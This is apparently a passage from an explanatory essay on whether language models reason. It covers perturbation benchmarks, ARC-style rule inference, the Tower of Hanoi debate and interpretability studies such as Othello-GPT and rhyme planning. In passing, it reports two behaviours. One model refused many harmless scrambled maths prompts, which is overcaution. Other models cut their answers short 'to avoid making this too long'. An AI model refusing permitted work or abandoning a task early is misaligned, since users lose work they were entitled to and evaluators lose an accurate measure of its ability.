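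Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are much harder to attribute to chance. They added a clause to maths problems that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4, and that of the small model Phi-3-mini from 80.7 to 18.0.

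This looks like a shortcut that works well in schoolbooks, where nearly every number in a problem is there to be used. A later experiment, reported in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), supports that reading. Irrelevant clauses without digits had no measurable effect on accuracy, while those with digits reduced it by 5 to 7 percentage points. The drop was roughly one and a half to two times as large for clauses like the one about the small kiwis, whose numbers seem to belong in the calculation.

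Schoolchildren use the same shortcut, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any. Some of their questions are also a little unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why it is there.

### What happens with models from 2026

Newer models perform much better under changes of this sort. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) took problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One version reversed the letters of every word, and another alternated the words of two different problems and asked for the answer to one of them. The prompt always explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected.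 Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, but it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, and those refusals are weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

The accuracy of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell by up to 54 per cent on average. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. When Golikov and colleagues had such models solve several ordinary problems in a row within one answer, accuracy on the last problem also fell, even though its text was unchanged. A long stretch of working seems to interfere with what comes after it, and models produce a lot of working when they unscramble a problem.

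*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports similar results for the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic, which it varied by degrees in seven ways. Changes to format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, but these models did badly when a question rested on an impossible premise and they should have said it had no answer. This also fits the schoolbook shortcut, since schoolbook problems nearly always have an answer.

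Models also still struggle when a premise contradicts what they have learned about the world. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent on questions with contrary-to-fact rules, and the model fell back on familiar facts in its written reasoning. Much larger models have difficulty with a looser version of the task. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them on the long-run consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. These results are harder to interpret than those for sums in base 9, because the task requires a lot of knowledge as well as reasoning, and people can reasonably disagree about the answers.

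The claim that changing a problem's wording or numbers is enough to make a language model fail was partly true in 2023 and 2024, but it is mostly false of the best models tested in 2026. Robustness to such changes shows that the rule a model has found still works after them, but not which rule it is.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Another way to find out which rule a solver used is to ask. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), using puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. The puzzles follow the format of ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure humanlike abstraction. Models' scores on ARC have since risen steeply. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation that the solver has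 to infer and apply to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and its designers meant them to be easy for people.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. They had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, Beger and colleagues used the answers and rules of people who had solved the same tasks as images in an earlier study. With text input, o3 got 77.1 per cent of the grids right, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2, against 73 per cent for people. (Claude's score would have been 72.5 per cent if the scoring had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.)

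The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but relied on colour numbers, which are an arbitrary code, and it produced the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude and Gemini both proposed a rule about the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which happened to produce the right answer.

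Beger and colleagues classified the models' rules as intended, unintended or wrong, mostly for runs in which the models could write and execute Python code. In those runs, o3's accuracy was 75.6 per cent, but about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people.

These percentages cover only the tasks that each group got right. Multiplying them by each group's accuracy gives the share of all tasks on which it both produced the right grid and stated the intended rule. That share is nearly the same for o3 (75.6 per cent × 72.7 per cent, or about 55 per cent) and the human participants (73 per cent × 74.0 per cent, or about 54 per cent).

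The human figure is so low because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Some people wrote something unclear, and others nothing useful. If all these people had the intended rule in mind, the human share rises to 73 per cent × 92.8 per cent, or about 68 per cent.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Both, among all tasks |
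|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 44% |
| People, if no unclassified rule was the intended one | 73% | 74.0% | 54% |
| People, if every unclassified rule was the intended one | 73% | 92.8% | 68% |

The truth is probably nearer the top of the human range, since 91 per cent of the human rules that the researchers could classify were the intended ones. But we can't be sure, because people who write careless descriptions may also think less carefully. The unclassified rules also affect the contrast between 27 and 7 per cent. If all of them were bad, the human figure would rise from 7 to 26 per cent.

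Accuracy scores can also understate a model's ability to identify the intended rule. Claude stated the intended rule for 30 per cent of the grids it got wrong, compared with 9 per cent for o3. Claude and o3 each stated the intended rule for about 57 per cent of all tasks, although o3's grid accuracy was 20 percentage points higher.

The effect is much larger with images. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the tasks. The corresponding figures were 6.9 and 14.4 per cent for Claude, and 5.8 and 23.5 per cent for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Gemini described the right transformation about four times as often as it carried it out, so if only its grids were scored, it would seem to have almost no grasp of these concepts.

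### How much the unintended rules matter

All this assumes that a model's stated rule is the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the grids in over 90 per cent of cases. This supports the assumption for wrong answers, but less so for right ones, because an intended and an unintended rule can produce the same correct grid, and a model could follow one and report the other.

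Two or three examples never determine a single rule, just as no finite list of sums can distinguish addition from Kripke's "quus". Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers is a definite procedure, and finding it probably took more work than noticing the top and bottom objects, so it would be odd to say that Gemini wasn't reasoning at all. But the rule isn't general, because it would fail if someone recoloured the grid. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. They claim only that models miss the humanlike abstraction more often than people do.

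Even that comparison is imperfect, because people saw colours while the models saw numbers, which may suggest rules about numbers. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they got the puzzles as tables of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that other researchers have treated high scores on the same tables as proof of humanlike abstraction. In a small follow-up, they replaced the digits in the public ARC tasks with symbols such as "!" and "?" and tested GPT-5.2, a newer model. Over two runs, its accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. They think the model had become too used to the digits in training, but rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a model to process.

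The study has other limits, most of which its authors list. They tested each model only once per task in the main experiment and did not use the highest reasoning settings. When they repeated 48 of the tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same group on all three runs only about 55 per cent of the time, so we shouldn't assume that o3 has a fixed strategy for each puzzle. Sorting the rules took judgement, though four people who did it independently agreed about 85 per cent of the time. Most importantly, the three models all date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact percentages are out of date. The method would work equally well on a current model.

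### Solving a puzzle ten times

If a model has found the rule behind a puzzle, it should be able to apply that rule to many new grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with a program that generates new puzzles around the same 16 concepts as the original ConceptARC. The resulting collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The original tasks had at most three test grids each. The new tasks can't have been in the models' training data, whereas the original ones have been public since 2023.

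The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues take this to mean that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. If the model had solved either every grid in a task or none, it would have solved all ten in about 63 per cent of the tasks. With an independent 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent. The actual figure lies between these, so the model had a dependable rule for some tasks, while for many others it had a partial rule or applied the right one unreliably. Even occasional mistakes lower the all-ten score sharply. Someone who knows every rule but gets an average of one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

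Three examples may be too few to rule out the partial rules. The researchers also trained a small network, which is not a language model, on these puzzles alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the tasks with three examples per task, and in 58 per cent with 24. This suggests that some failures come from ambiguous evidence rather than an inability to form a rule, but it doesn't prove it, because more examples also mean more training.

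Mondorf and colleagues then recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the three examples, and tested whether tasks with something in common had similar states. In the early layers, tasks with similar layouts had similar states. In later layers, similarity depended more on the operation the tasks required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. Where this effect was strongest, two tasks with the same operation were closer than two with different operations 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was still 71.6 per cent when they compared only tasks that looked alike.

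So the model represents something fairly abstract, namely what one has to do to the objects, across puzzles that look quite different. This grouping was stronger than the grouping by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside", at 64.5 per cent. That fits Beger and colleagues' finding that models form general rules but not always the ones people would choose. However, the result is a correlation. To show that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles, the researchers would have to alter its internal states and see whether the answers change, as studies of models' circuits do. They also tested only open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones.

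### Following the rules of an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to create a direct conflict between the meaning of instructions and a model's habits. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples, and asked for text in those languages. They chose rules that would make a correct answer look very unlike ordinary text, so that a model that only continued familiar sequences of symbols would tend to get it wrong.

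One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in normal English. In another, it described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical story, the listed pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57 per cent in the second. The list's effect thus depended on what the prompt said to do with it.

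The translation tasks were much harder. In one of them, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked the past, present and future in one language, but the future, past and present in another. Copying an ending therefore gave the wrong tense, so the model had to work out which tense the ending marked and then find the other language's ending for that tense. It had to satisfy about 15 such constraints at once. Every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did, and Qwen3 in reasoning mode sometimes got it exactly right. In a still harder version, the answer used none of the characters in the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning still did fairly well, GPT-4o did poorly, and two weaker models showed no clear sign of following the rules.

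Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that some abstraction exists, and a few successes are enough to show that. They searched several large collections of training text for parts of their prompts and answers and found nothing relevant, which makes memorisation very unlikely. I therefore see no plausible way to explain the successes from how often symbols occur together. But few people now defend such a crude version of the parrot claim, and the study doesn't address the argument that models lack communicative intentions. Accuracy also fell as the symbols became stranger, as it did for GPT-4 in base 9 and GPT-5.2 with punctuation marks, though a general rule should work equally well with any symbols.

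### People also reason better about familiar things

One reply to the evidence of failure is that human reasoning depends on content too. The standard example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people get it wrong. They do far better on a logically identical version in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show drinks and ages.

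Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with models on this task and two others in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They found that people and models both reason more accurately when the content of a problem supports the logically correct answer. Wu and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4, whose accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

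People find it hard to accept a valid argument for a conclusion they think is false. If a similar drop in accuracy showed that a model has no general rules, it would show that people have none either. The similarity does not show that models and people reason in the same way, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and a model trained on human writing might pick up human mistakes. The comparison also does not cover every failure, since people would hardly find a school problem harder because someone had changed the numbers a little.

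Extra time may be a better way to tell the cases apart. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in base 9 if rushed, but about as well as usual if they had unlimited time and could check their work. They didn't test this, though it seems right for anyone who understands carrying. In 2023, writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 only from 23 to 39 per cent. The reasoning models of 2026 can write for much longer, and GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, generally did well on problems it had to unscramble before solving.

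## Why do models fail at long puzzles whose solution they can describe?

In principle, a transformer can carry out very long procedures by writing out intermediate steps. In June 2025, researchers at Apple, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, reported that the reasoning models of the time failed on procedures of surprisingly modest length. Critics replied within days, and much of the argument since has been about whether a model has failed to reason if it can describe a puzzle's solution but gets a move wrong.

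### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

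The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times per model and compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On hard ones, both kinds got almost nothing right. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks.

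Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This was most noticeable in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly improved, and the collapse came at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

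### How small errors compound

A much simpler explanation is that long answers offer more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had used this argument for years to claim that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". If each step is right with probability p, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi, counting each move as a step.

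| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77 per cent of the time and the 12-disk one about 2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model is no worse at any single move. A sharp drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of its understanding.

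*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

Correcting errors can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of moves wrong, but we run it three times on each move and take the majority answer. If its errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and success on eight disks rises from 8 to 93 per cent. So LeCun's argument shows that language models need either a tiny error rate or some way of catching mistakes to produce long correct answers, not that such answers are out of reach.

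### Was it just bad luck?

Shojaee and colleagues deny that random sampling was the main cause of the collapse. They ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, so that it always took the most probable token, and it failed completely at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and did not collapse until nine disks. Sampling also helped a little in Blocks World.

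This is good evidence that unlucky sampling is not the main cause, but most of the argument that errors compound still holds. A model can give the highest probability to a wrong move, and at temperature zero it will then make that mistake every time. A longer solution has more positions where this might happen.

The simple formula fits less well with where the models went wrong. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50. That suggests an error rate of about 2 per cent per move, which would spoil almost half of all five-disk solutions, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. The error rate evidently depended on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves so far, so a fixed p can't describe it.

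Failures on River Crossing are even harder to explain by length. The version with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and models often broke a rule by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that models had therefore seen few examples.

### Unsolvable crossings and a joke

The first published comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections.

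One explanation was that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early because the full answer would be too long. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves space for a 12-disk solution but not for a 13-disk one. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded in a later version that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. He suggested that models were stopping before they reached it, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures on very long puzzles, but it doesn't explain why a model would make an illegal move at step 40.

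The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving those cases. They dropped them from their revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They added that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. In a reply reported by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR thought that offering a program instead of thousands of error-prone moves showed good judgement. He also asked why anyone should assess the model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run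 code.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who bans calculators already knows the answer and wants to see how the student gets there. This is a reasonable defence of their test, but it also limits what the test can show. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks, so a model may need little more than memory to write one. But if the solution is so familiar, a model's failure to copy it out for 255 moves is weak evidence of whether it could have devised the solution.

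The comment went viral, and many people cited it as a refutation. Lawsen then explained that it was a joke and full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he "realised I'd messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality. The point about unsolvable puzzles doesn't depend on the comment's origin as a joke, because anyone can check it.

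### Trying again with fairer puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 10 times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached, so no single answer was long enough to hit an output limit. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and struggled with as few as four disks. The pair often used many tokens making legal moves back and forth without making progress, so writing more was not enough to solve the puzzle.

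The researchers infer that the models have some real weakness at long tasks. They have shown that output limits can't be the whole explanation, but they haven't ruled out compounding errors. Splitting a solution into short answers doesn't stop errors from compounding if all 255 moves still have to be right and nobody corrects the wrong ones.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When every puzzle had a solution, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is simple despite its length, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeatedly, without ever separating an actor from their agent. The solution takes 197 crossings, so the result does show that Gemini could repeat a pattern nearly 200 times without a mistake. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this method doesn't work and few sequences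 of moves succeed. Gemini had little trouble with the puzzles for a two-person boat, the kind on which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. So the early River Crossing failures, which were the hardest to explain by the length of the solution, were not common to all reasoning models even in 2025.

### Losing count

Researchers have since looked more closely at which steps go wrong. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three models from 2025 a rule for the Tower of Hanoi that needs no planning. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of n, counted from the right, gives the disk to move at step n, counted from the smallest. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves at step 12. The models' accuracy still fell to near zero as the number of moves grew.

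Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. In a long run of similar tokens, such as digits or disk numbers, a model should attend to only a few, but it also picks up a little from the rest. They propose that these small errors add up and produce a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. They use this idea to derive a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. The formula predicts accuracy near 100 per cent on short tasks and a steep fall as tasks get longer. Across eight tasks and 200,000 prompts, it fitted most of the results well, while the simple formula pⁿ fitted badly.

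A good fit doesn't prove that attention causes the failures, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Their multiplication experiment is more convincing. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place (7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9). With these labels, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. The labels contain no new mathematics, but they make the digits easier to track.

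In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) report a similar result for Checker Jumping. They gave each model the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing it only the current board. The models handled most moves reliably but got a few wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was to miscount a long row of identical pieces when writing out the new board. GPT-5.2, for example, would choose a good move but then add an extra blue piece.

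Taking a vote among the model's answers doesn't help, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces a side, none with 15 and 96 per cent with 16, so length was not the main difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and combined the results. GPT-5.2 often got a hard move right if it had started a little earlier. With this method, its success rate with 15 pieces a side, which takes 255 moves, rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

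Voting works much better for the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number and errors are spread more evenly. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had models vote on each one, and completed more than a million moves without an error. The models could carry out every step of a puzzle far larger than those at which the models in Apple's study had failed, as long as the surrounding software kept track of the position and filtered out mistakes.

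### Models from 2026

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck calls Apple's results "wrong" and blames a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. He gives no figures, and he works for the company that makes the models, but his claim is quite plausible given how much else has improved. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, which requires a long chain of steps without a fatal mistake.

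*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested slightly older models on newly generated problems of 44 kinds, including the Tower of Hanoi, all small enough for the answers to fit. GPT-5's overall accuracy was still 16.8 per cent lower without tools than with them. Pushkin and Abbé (March 2026) tested GPT-5.2, but only at a low reasoning setting. Both results suggest that the weakness outlasted the models in Apple's paper, though they don't show how GPT-5.5 or its successors would do.

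### Slips and ignorance

People also fail to carry out procedures they know. Solving the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi at one move per second would take 68 minutes, and hardly anyone could write down all 4,095 moves without a mistake, especially with no pegs and disks to look at. If someone made a mistake at move 900, we would blame tiredness or lost concentration, not an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues had no human participants, so they can't say how much worse the models were than people.

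Following a given algorithm also takes very little reasoning. A program of a dozen lines does it perfectly, but that does not make it better at reasoning than a person who loses count. The distinction between performance and competence fits the evidence well here, because the models improved greatly when researchers labelled the digits or filtered out errors. These aids should not help a system that lacks a method for solving the puzzle.

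The comparison with people is limited, though, because someone who puts a large disk on a small one can usually see the mistake and take it back. On the hardest puzzles, the models Apple tested often settled on a wrong solution early and used the rest of their tokens without finding a right one. Failing to notice an error seems to be stronger evidence of poor reasoning than making one. Reliability also matters in its own right. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not that counts as reasoning.

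Some evidence also suggests that models don't always have one procedure to apply. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm and are drawing on a growing stock of examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition partly support him. They were so erratic that Raju and Netrapalli's formula didn't fit them at all, and the two researchers suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its errors fitted the formula. So the model could follow a general method for addition, but apparently didn't stick to one without being told to.

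## What happens inside a model before it answers?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic errors in addition suggest that it switches between methods, but errors alone can't show whether it does. Interpretability researchers look for better evidence in the network itself. They can inspect every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain. They can also change any of those numbers and run the network again, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

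### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input. One way to study them is to train a probe, as Hong and colleagues did for multiplication. For example, researchers can collect a model's activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects and train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

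Finding information in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from traces of the input words, so careful researchers run the same probe on an untrained network and compare the results.

To find out whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Some later part of the network must therefore have depended on that information.

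*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows that a representation can be read from a model's activations during a task that doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages, with different tasks. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read "Spanish" from the activations in every task. They then replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

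The model must have used some information about the language to keep writing in Spanish. If a change has no effect, the network may just have another copy of that information elsewhere. A change that does have an effect can also mislead, because it may push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. The most convincing experiments therefore predict a specific new answer, such as Victor Hugo, which damage alone would be unlikely to produce.

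### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The data included no description of the board or of which squares were next to each other.

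On new games, the model's first choice was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It can't have memorised the games, because the error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues trained it without any of the games that began with one particular move of the four possible.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Looking up who played on each square would not be enough, because a disc can change colour many times afterwards. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, against about 26 per cent on an untrained network. These probes were themselves small neural networks. Simpler probes, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong over 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent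 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes did poorly because they were trained to detect black and white, while the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right more than 99 per cent of the time from about halfway through the network.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If the change had not affected its predictions, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked equally well on another 1,000 positions that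 no legal game can reach, and which therefore can't have appeared in the network's training data.

By Millière and Buckner's minimal definition, a world model is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of part of the world and that the system depends on to succeed. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. Some cognitive scientists also require that the system can use the model to try out possible futures, and there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. But looking ahead would have helped it little in training, since the games were random and it only had to predict legal next moves.

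### Rhymes, states and spiders

Othello is a small game with fixed rules, which leaves open whether anything similar happens in models trained on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", many of which stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing activations in the original model.

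One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it identified the state as an intermediate step. They also found a shortcut to the answer that worked alongside the two steps.

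In another experiment, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could in principle leave the choice of rhyme until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

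Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half of the poems. The published examples are the successes, so they show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for planned rhymes in 23 open-weight models with a much simpler method. They took one set of opening lines that rhyme with "sick" and another that rhyme with "pain", and averaged the model's activations at the end of each set. For a new line that rhymes with "sick", they then changed the activations h at a single token:

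h′ = h + 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

This usually made the next line rhyme with "pain" instead. It worked with other rhymes too, and it also changed words earlier in the line. Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model complete the rest. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already led towards that rhyme.

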